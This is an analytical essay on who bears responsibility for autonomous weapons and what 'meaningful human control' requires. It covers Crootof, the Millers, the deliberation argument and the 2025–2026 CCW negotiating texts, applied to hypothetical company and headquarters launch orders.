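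Asaro also distinguished several purposes of accountability, including preventing a repeat of the mistake, compensating for the loss and punishing wrongdoers. Different people serve each purpose. Engineers have to correct a faulty signal library, a government can pay compensation, and a court punishes whoever was at fault. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) raises the concern that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because they divide up decision-making. That is a good reason to record who decided what, but it doesn't show that the person nearest the attack must make the decision.

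The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic would make meaningful human control a legal requirement. A court could then convict a commander for using a weapon without that control, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. This is a clever solution because the offence would no longer depend on what the weapon unexpectedly did. The clinic expects the responsible commander or operator to be someone who chooses when the weapon fires on targets.

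However, a law that always holds someone responsible may blame the wrong person. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) writes that an uninformed operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is likely to be a legal and moral scapegoat. Automation bias makes this danger worse, because an army could blame operators for trusting a machine that the army had trained them to trust.

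Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, places more of the blame on those higher in the chain of command. The law requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, so a chain of command is morally culpable if it authorises a weapon it cannot reliably understand in the setting where it will be used. On this view, the headquarters that signed the 30-day order could not shift all the blame to the officers who carried it out.

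Roff's interview suggests another reason to keep orders narrow, whoever signs them. The longer the gap between a decision and a strike, the more plausibly the person who decided can say they neither knew nor intended what happened. A general could honestly say this about a village that filled with refugees three weeks after the order, while the company commander would find it hard to say about a village that was on that morning's map.

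### Dolphins, dogs and dereliction of duty

Roff has compared autonomous weapons with trained military animals. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* describes the US Navy's bottlenose dolphins and sea lions, which mostly find mines and recover objects. Each animal forms a unit with its trainer but works alone in open water, where the trainer cannot see it and has to rely on it to follow orders.

Armed forces do not put military dolphins on trial for any harm they cause. *When Robots Go To War* similarly notes that military working dogs are alive and conscious but have no responsibilities that could expose them to punishment. If an animal hurts the wrong person, it is sensible to ask whether its handler did their job. A handler who knowingly released an unreliable animal might be guilty of dereliction of duty, the military offence of failing to perform one's duties.

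This charge fits autonomous weapons better than command responsibility does, because it does not require the animal or weapon to have committed a crime. Under American military law, negligence is enough. But the sentence is normally much lighter than for a war crime, and the army that brings the charge may be reluctant to examine its own weapons closely.

Under this comparison, responsibility falls first on the person who releases the weapon. The comparison is less helpful for judging anyone else's responsibility, because the dolphin's handler also trains it, whereas the company commander did not design or test the munitions. In *Limits of Analogy* (2018), Crootof warns that governments cannot simply apply rules made for other entities to autonomous weapons and need new law. She is right that rules for dolphins would work poorly for weapons, but the comparison still shows that a person can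 fail in a duty even when the thing they released cannot commit an offence.

### Control as whatever responsible command requires

The American legal scholar Geoffrey Corn holds that an autonomous weapon must be subordinate to responsible command. The Hague Regulations of 1907 already required this of militias, recognising them as lawful fighting forces only if, among other things, they had a commander responsible for his subordinates. A weapon that no commander could direct or restrain would therefore have no proper place in an army.

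Corn's requirement does not favour a captain over a general. A textbook he co-wrote, which Matthew Miller cites, bases a commander's criminal liability on the relationship with subordinates rather than the level of command. The deciding factor is whether the commander actually has authority over how soldiers use the weapon.

Matthew Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise command responsibly. From this he derives three requirements for the weapon's design. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can do and explain this to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

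He applies this to an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. On roads far from towns, limiting where and when the weapon operates may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians out. Nearer a town, the commander may also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places the weapon must not strike. In the town, a person may have to supervise the weapon or approve its targets, and the commander might send piloted helicopters instead. If the enemy could jam the link to the weapon, the commander would decide beforehand whether it should continue or stop when it lost contact.

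Miller also describes how accountability would work after a mistake. Suppose one of the company commander's munitions destroys a weather service's radar van and kills the two people inside. His model suggests different answers depending on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|
| The company commander knew the van was there and did not exclude its location | The company commander, for the decision to launch |
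| Testers knew that the munition confuses the two kinds of radar, but headquarters never told the units | Officers at headquarters, for failing to train and inform them |
| The same mistake happened last week and nobody looked into it | The commanders who should have reported or investigated it |
| Nobody could have foreseen the mistake | Probably nobody, in a criminal court |

Miller does not regard the last case as a loophole specific to autonomous weapons. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the crew that dropped it has probably not broken the law either. But somebody, most likely a high headquarters with access to experts, must then investigate. If investigators cannot work out why an AI system acted as it did, commanders may have to restrict it severely or stop using it.

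He argues that a mistake can be truly unforeseeable only the first time. This is too optimistic. If all 40 munitions share a fault, the first time may include 40 wrong strikes. A complicated weapon might also fail in a different way each time, although after several failures a commander should at least foresee more.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to punish a crime only if a crime was committed. A malfunction may not be a crime, so the doctrine doesn't automatically cover a commander who fails to investigate it. States could make that failure an offence, and Miller's account of a commander's duties would be a good basis for doing so.

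His model leaves the disputed threshold open because it bases a commander's obligations on control over "the whole military operation or attack", the units that the two sides disagree about. The 30-day order has limits on place and time, as he requires. It fails only if those limits are too loose to protect civilians, a question that falls under the duties in Article 57.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

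The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) offers a different answer to the responsibility gap. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up pictures, analysts conclude that the soldier was right, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person contributes separately, but they share an aim and depend on one another. Miller therefore holds each of them individually responsible for the killing, jointly with the others.

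Seumas Miller's account avoids the mistake of assuming that nobody is responsible when no single person is guilty. On his account, both the people nearest the attack and the commanders above them bear responsibility. Other things being equal, he would punish commanders more heavily than their subordinates, and he would sometimes hold the whole unit liable too. Armies can also design jobs so that each person knows beforehand what they will have to answer for.

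It does not make every delegation acceptable, however. He thinks armed forces should prohibit lethal weapons that no human can override once they are active. He would allow some weapons that act unless a person stops them. He sees no moral requirement to judge each attacker separately when a very large number approach at once. He is more troubled by the case of a single attacker near civilians, where someone ought to judge the particular strike but has no time to.

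Shared responsibility works best after an attack, when an inquiry can establish what each person contributed. The moral objection to autonomous weapons concerns whether anyone considered the attack beforehand, which shared responsibility doesn't guarantee.

### The argument that killing requires deliberation

Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, told UN talks that the principles of humanity can be seen to require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks" (Nash, 2014, *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*). He linked this to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people when no specific rule does.

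The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic developed the argument with Human Rights Watch. Its strictest version has four premises:

1. A decision to kill someone must respect the value of that person's life.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can make such a decision.
3. A machine does not understand this.
4. An advance decision about a category of people is not a decision about the particular person who dies.

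It follows that a weapon may not kill a person unless a human being has considered and decided on that killing. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the objection concerns the process by which someone dies, so more sophisticated technology does not answer it. The argument does not depend on how often the weapon is wrong.

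Most people accept the first premise, even if they disagree about what respect requires in war. The clinic supports the second by pointing to empathy, which can hold a person back from killing, and to the human ability to apply general principles to particular situations. Philosophers and government experts at the 2014 talks also argued for the third premise, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Seumas Miller adds that programmers can give a machine only physical substitutes for moral ideas. It could follow a rule to shoot at armed figures in a certain colour of uniform without understanding why killing them might be justified.

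The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because people often make serious moral decisions in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which a patient decides in advance which treatments to accept. Commanders would deliberate before deploying the weapon, when they had time to do so properly.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient decides about their own life, whereas a commander would be deciding about strangers who have not consented. But the proposal shows that deliberation need not happen in the last few seconds. An officer who spends an hour on a plan may think harder about the people it will kill than an operator with six seconds to approve a strike.

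### An artillery crew, a mine and a sniper

Ordinary weapons are a useful test, because an argument that condemned nearly all of them would prove too much.

Suppose an artillery crew shells a wood where scouts have seen an enemy company. The crew doesn't know how many soldiers are there, let alone whether one of them is trying to surrender, and nobody decides to kill any particular soldier. If the argument requires a decision about each person killed, it rules out this attack and most other uses of artillery, a result few of its supporters seem to want.

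Those who hold that each killing needs a human decision could defend artillery fire into a wood on the grounds that people chose the wood and knew roughly who was in it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own victims. This difference is real, but the defence accepts deliberation about a group as sufficient. A company commander who launches autonomous munitions at soldiers in one particular trench can also deliberate about a group.

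The argument gives a clearer result for a mine that explodes when someone steps on it, because whoever laid the mine decided nothing about that person. The 1997 ban on such mines does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at the situation, and the clinic sees this as evidence that human control matters to states. An older example is the 1907 convention on naval mines, which required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Still, the 1997 ban was mainly a response to civilian deaths, so it doesn't prove that governments accept the moral argument.

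A sniper comes closest to meeting the standard that each killing needs a human decision. The sniper may watch one soldier for several minutes, see him light a cigarette, and decide not to fire even though the law would allow the shot. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a preset target profile leaves no room for that kind of mercy. But in much of the killing in war, no one deliberates about the individual target, as when a machine-gunner fires at a hedge in the dark.

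Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, made a more modest claim, which the clinic quotes. He objected that autonomous weapons exclude "a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". A duty to deliberate only where feasible excuses the machine-gunner and perhaps the artillery crew. It might also excuse attacks by a weapon that has lost its radio link, unless we count the army's earlier decision to use a weapon that would be out of contact. I think we should count it, since an army could otherwise avoid the duty by choosing weapons that make deliberation impossible.

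### A decision for each person killed

If all four premises are true, judging each attack is not enough. A commander might lawfully judge an attack on 20 soldiers as a whole, but under this argument somebody would have to consider each of the 20. Even approving each engagement would sometimes fall short, because one strike on a lorry can kill ten people. The requirement would be stricter still if it included bystanders, whom the law of proportionality treats as expected losses without requiring a decision about each person.

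Nash's conclusion is therefore weaker than the one this version of the argument reaches. He asked for moral reasoning over individual attacks, and Article 36 and Roff both accept that an attack may include several targets. To reach his conclusion, we have to relax the fourth premise and allow a person to deliberate about a group. The person must then be able to have that group in mind, as they can with "the soldiers in that trench" but not with "any soldier who enters the valley this month".

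The argument has much less force when the target is equipment such as a missile, which has no dignity to violate. The company commander's radar vehicles are a harder case because they have crews. With three people in each, 40 successful strikes could kill 120 people without anyone having considered them individually. However, the munitions do not select those people for their own features, and the commander has at least judged the vehicles worth destroying. The argument is considerably stronger against a weapon that targets people, which helps explain why the ICRC wants to ban such weapons but only restrict the others.

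Roff has tested that distinction by playing devil's advocate. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that if the only objection to targeting people is that sensors cannot recognise combatants, better data might one day remove it. A lasting ban needs a moral ground, which the deliberation argument could provide, but she doubts that states would agree to a ban based on the Martens Clause.

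### Fewer wrongful deaths

The most serious reply is that saving lives matters more than who makes the decision. NDU Press (2020) reports that supporters consider autonomous systems typically more precise than people and free of the anger, revenge and frustration that lead to war crimes. If soldiers clearing a district would wrongly kill ten civilians and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill four, requiring human decisions would lead to six more deaths.

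Defenders of the moral claim can answer that the number of deaths does not settle every moral question. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. Defenders can also point out that a machine that lacks anger also lacks compassion, and would never refuse an order to massacre a village.

The comparison with the surgeon is not very persuasive, because the visitor would otherwise live, whereas an army may lawfully kill enemy soldiers whether a person or a machine selects them. The soldiers' complaint is about how they are killed, and it is hard to see why that should outweigh the lives of six civilians. If those were the only two choices, the autonomous weapon would be the better one.

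Autonomous weapons and tired soldiers firing rifles are seldom the only two options, because precision does not require autonomy. A person can choose the target and let a guided weapon hit it accurately, which may spare the same civilians while keeping the human decision. An army that defends autonomous weapons on the ground that they spare civilians should therefore compare them with the best alternative under human direction.

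## How states have worded the requirement in UN talks

The moral argument for a human decision has had little visible effect on the UN talks. According to Human Rights Watch, the report that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 drops a reference to ethical considerations that earlier drafts contained. The report requires human judgement and control as a means of complying with the law. Governments spent three years on the wording of this requirement and still disagree about what people have to judge and when.

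### How individual attacks dropped out

In 2013 Article 36 asked governments for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Many delegations took up "meaningful human control", but the texts that everyone could accept did not mention individual attacks. The United States preferred "judgment", the word in its own directive. In September 2026 Belgium reminded the group that many delegations, including its own, had started from meaningful human control, and that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

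By 2019 the group had agreed on a different formula. According to the American delegate, its report that year concluded that people must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command and control. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes another early attempt at consensus, under which states would ensure that "a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context".

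Both formulas specify who must be involved, but neither defines the scope of what that person has to judge. A chain of command runs from a company commander up to a ministry, and an "operational context" could cover one valley for an afternoon or a province for a month.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. In 2025 the draft began to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase includes both "judgement" and "control", the nouns that the two camps wanted, and "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances.

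The chair also circulated a background paper on the phrase. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether the phrase acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". He also asked what should determine the amount and timing of control.

If control could not be indirect, a person would have to be involved each time a weapon selected a target, which comes close to requiring approval for each engagement. By September 2026, most of the delegations that spoke had accepted that control could be indirect. Sri Lanka, the clearest exception, called the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission, although it too accepted that real operations raised practical difficulties.

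Accepting indirect control does not settle how long before the strike a person may exercise it.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It says states "should" ensure this through several measures. Under these measures, a human must assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. The weapon must have effects that can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". It must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it must have either a means of timely deactivation or a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

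The draft never uses the words "individual attacks" or "commander". It mentions operators in the definition, as the people who do not intervene, and in a provision on training. But one prohibition does refer to attacks, forbidding the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. That rule would be hard to obey without thinking about particular attacks, although the draft does not say how many attacks one assessment may cover.

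Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft called for human control but did not make clear that weapons lacking it were prohibited. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, and cared less about which of the competing phrases the ban used.

### Why the order of the words mattered

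In August 2026 the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of 1 September on the change, because in the new order "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel welcomed the change. It thought the old phrase seemed to require ongoing human control over the weapon, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that focusing on one person at one point in a weapon's life cycle could leave out the other controls.

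Pakistan replied that only people set a search area or a time limit, and that the new order suggested a machine could control itself. This reading was plausible, since Finland argued the same afternoon that people cannot abort an attack after a certain point, but that the "self-control of the system" can abort it at any time.

China's position shows that a state's choice of phrase reveals little about where it sets the threshold. China wanted human control at the core of the provision and asked to restore the earlier word order. But it also wanted to keep a sentence saying that constant control was unnecessary, and to delete the limits on scale, duration and area, leaving only the limit on types of target. Under this version, an army could claim to have human control over a weapon that searched for targets indefinitely.

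The chair tried to reassure both sides with a second sentence, in which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". Greece and Colombia thought this made it clear enough that the control was human.

### One determination, or the ability to make another

That second sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use would be lawful. This condition came closer to requiring judgement over each attack than anything in the December draft, since a person can hardly anticipate the effects of "the attack" without having a particular attack in mind.

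Israel objected for that reason, fearing that states might read the condition as "requiring human determination in each specific use". It proposed removing the condition so that the text would require a lawful result without prescribing who decided what. Israel had made a related argument about how to define these weapons. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate says that once personnel have determined the specific targets, a human has already made the critical judgement. Israel therefore wanted to drop a reference to the moment of engagement from the definition.

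Norway and Pakistan thought the condition demanded too little. Norway read it as suggesting that a determination before activation was always enough, although the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require people to reassess. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making its determination in good faith, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who planned diligently and then lost contact with the munitions would have shown care but lost that capacity.

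Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore answered with the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. It also thought that constant control contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway, which supported most of Ireland's text, said Singapore had misread it. On Norway's reading, if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

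Norway's interpretation answers Singapore fairly well. In air defence, the law may require no new judgement in the few seconds before interception, so nobody would need to be able to intervene. With a munition that searches for six hours, however, a new judgement could become necessary at any time.

The Red Cross took a position between these. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It would therefore accept indirect control, as long as that control applied to each attack.

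The United States acknowledged Ireland's worry about long delays between a human judgement and the strike. It proposed that people redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". It also said that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. How thorough the assessment has to be would depend on the time available. The proposal is more demanding than the American reputation in these talks might suggest, but it does not require people to repeat the assessment for each attack.

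### Limits on time, area and number

By 1 September the chair had removed the December draft's limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, but Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked him to restore it. Norway said that limiting how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone reauthorises it is a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

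Delegates also disagreed about whether the remaining limits were mandatory. Australia, Canada and Israel regarded them as measures to choose from as circumstances required. Pakistan did not want "a menu", but would accept wording that called them neither mandatory nor optional. The Red Cross insisted that every measure was necessary, though the details would vary, and pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration.

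The United States found one part of the proposal too weak. The text said that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects, and the United States replied that people need to limit them wherever the rules require it. But it rejected a demand that people be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", because the law does not "abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". It preferred a standard from the 1996 protocol on mines, under which an army neutralises a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. A munition that targets radars might serve that purpose until the enemy had no radars left.

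The table compares the December draft with the proposal that delegates debated on 1 September.

| | December 2025 draft | Chair's proposal, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is needed | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise "directly or indirectly" |
| Attacks | Bans use if the effects "in attack" cannot be anticipated and limited | People must determine from the anticipated effects of "the attack" that the use is lawful |
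| Who is responsible | A responsible chain of command and "those responsible for their use" | The same |
| Time and area | Limits on duration and geographical scope, and a "defined perimeter" | Limits on duration and geographical scope |
| Number of engagements | A limit on those the weapon carries out autonomously | Removed |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot significantly change its parameters without human intervention | A human must carry out or authorise any substantial change |
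| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

Belgium noted that if the rule on changes to the mission lets any human authorise them, the weapon could send its request to an employee of the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the person operating the system to give the authorisation.

### What the group adopted and what it removed

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

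The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them. He did not read out the specification or the list of measures, or say whether the report restored the limit on the number of engagements.

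According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Two days earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, a delegate had welcomed three of the last four terms as foundations for meaningful human control. Removing predictability bears directly on the threshold, because a commander can hardly judge an attack in advance without being able to predict what the weapon will do.

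Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers only the law of armed conflict, while earlier versions covered all international law. The chair describes the text a little more broadly. Norway had said that similar American wording would still include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement and that both countries prefer national guidelines to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

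Russia welcomed the result. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but says the forms and methods of control should be "left up to states to decide". That position would allow states to adopt any of the four thresholds.

Türkiye put its own interpretation on record hours before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text does not require constant direct control and that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that each state already has. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so its existing obligations differ from those of states that are.

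### Two more years

The expert group could only recommend next steps. The decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

Support for a treaty had grown by then. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and by September the figure was 76. Seventy of these states are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties, but decisions require consensus. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve anything and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye said its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

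The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the compromise gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of binding law was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, and reminded them that 163 states had voted for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

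The compromise is stronger than a mandate for more discussion because the group now has to produce an instrument. But it postpones the decision on what form the instrument will take, which affects how much the wording matters. States that expect a political declaration may accept strict language on control, since breaking it would have no legal consequences. If they expect a protocol, they are likely to go back over every word about attacks, time limits and capacity.

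### Which thresholds the texts allow

None of the texts requires a person to approve each engagement. They describe weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, and regulate those weapons rather than banning them all. A government can still require human approval for every strike by its own forces.

Each version gives some support to per-attack judgement. In the December draft, that support comes from the ban on weapons whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate, and in the proposal of 1 September it comes from the condition about "the attack". The adopted report ties human judgement to compliance with the law, so it requires a judgement for each attack to the extent that the law already does. States that read Article 57 as Roff and Moyes do will find that requirement in the report, but Israel and Türkiye will not, because they see no separate duty of human control in existing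 law.

The texts also permit control at the command level, since they don't specify a rank and nearly everyone accepts indirect control. The December draft would constrain a higher commander more, because its measures include limiting the number of engagements and it requires people to anticipate and control the effects.

The December draft includes life-cycle control only as an addition, whereas the British and Israeli statements would allow more of the control to be exercised at earlier stages. The final deletions removed the report's references to design, which makes it harder to claim that good design can replace a commander's judgement. The chair says, however, that the report keeps measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

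### The two orders under the September wording

The company commander's launch of 40 munitions would probably satisfy the wording of 1 September. The commander can estimate the attack's effects from the morning's reports, and has set the type of target, the area and a six-hour limit. Removing the limit on engagements makes no difference, because each munition can strike only once.

The commander's difficulty would be stopping the attack after launch. If a civilian convoy drove into the area in the second hour while the enemy was jamming the link, the munitions would fail the requirement of timely deactivation. Norway's version would also count against the launch, because the commander could not act on a new judgement. The American version might excuse the launch if keeping a link was not feasible. Under the December draft, a timer that destroyed the munitions after six hours could have been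 enough.

The headquarters order for a whole province also specifies a type of target, an area and a duration, so it satisfies the limits as easily as the company commander's order does. Because the text does not limit the number of engagements, the 120 back-to-back launches that fit into the 30 days could produce 4,800 strikes. If a human had to reauthorise the weapons after every 40 strikes, someone would have to make up to 119 further decisions. Without that rule, the text does not specify when anyone has to review the order.

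Whether the order complies then depends on the condition about "the attack". On the Red Cross's reading of the law, the order would meet that condition only if an officer made a new determination before each launch. Türkiye could reply that humans at headquarters authorised the mission parameters in advance, and that the text adds nothing to the law each state has already accepted.
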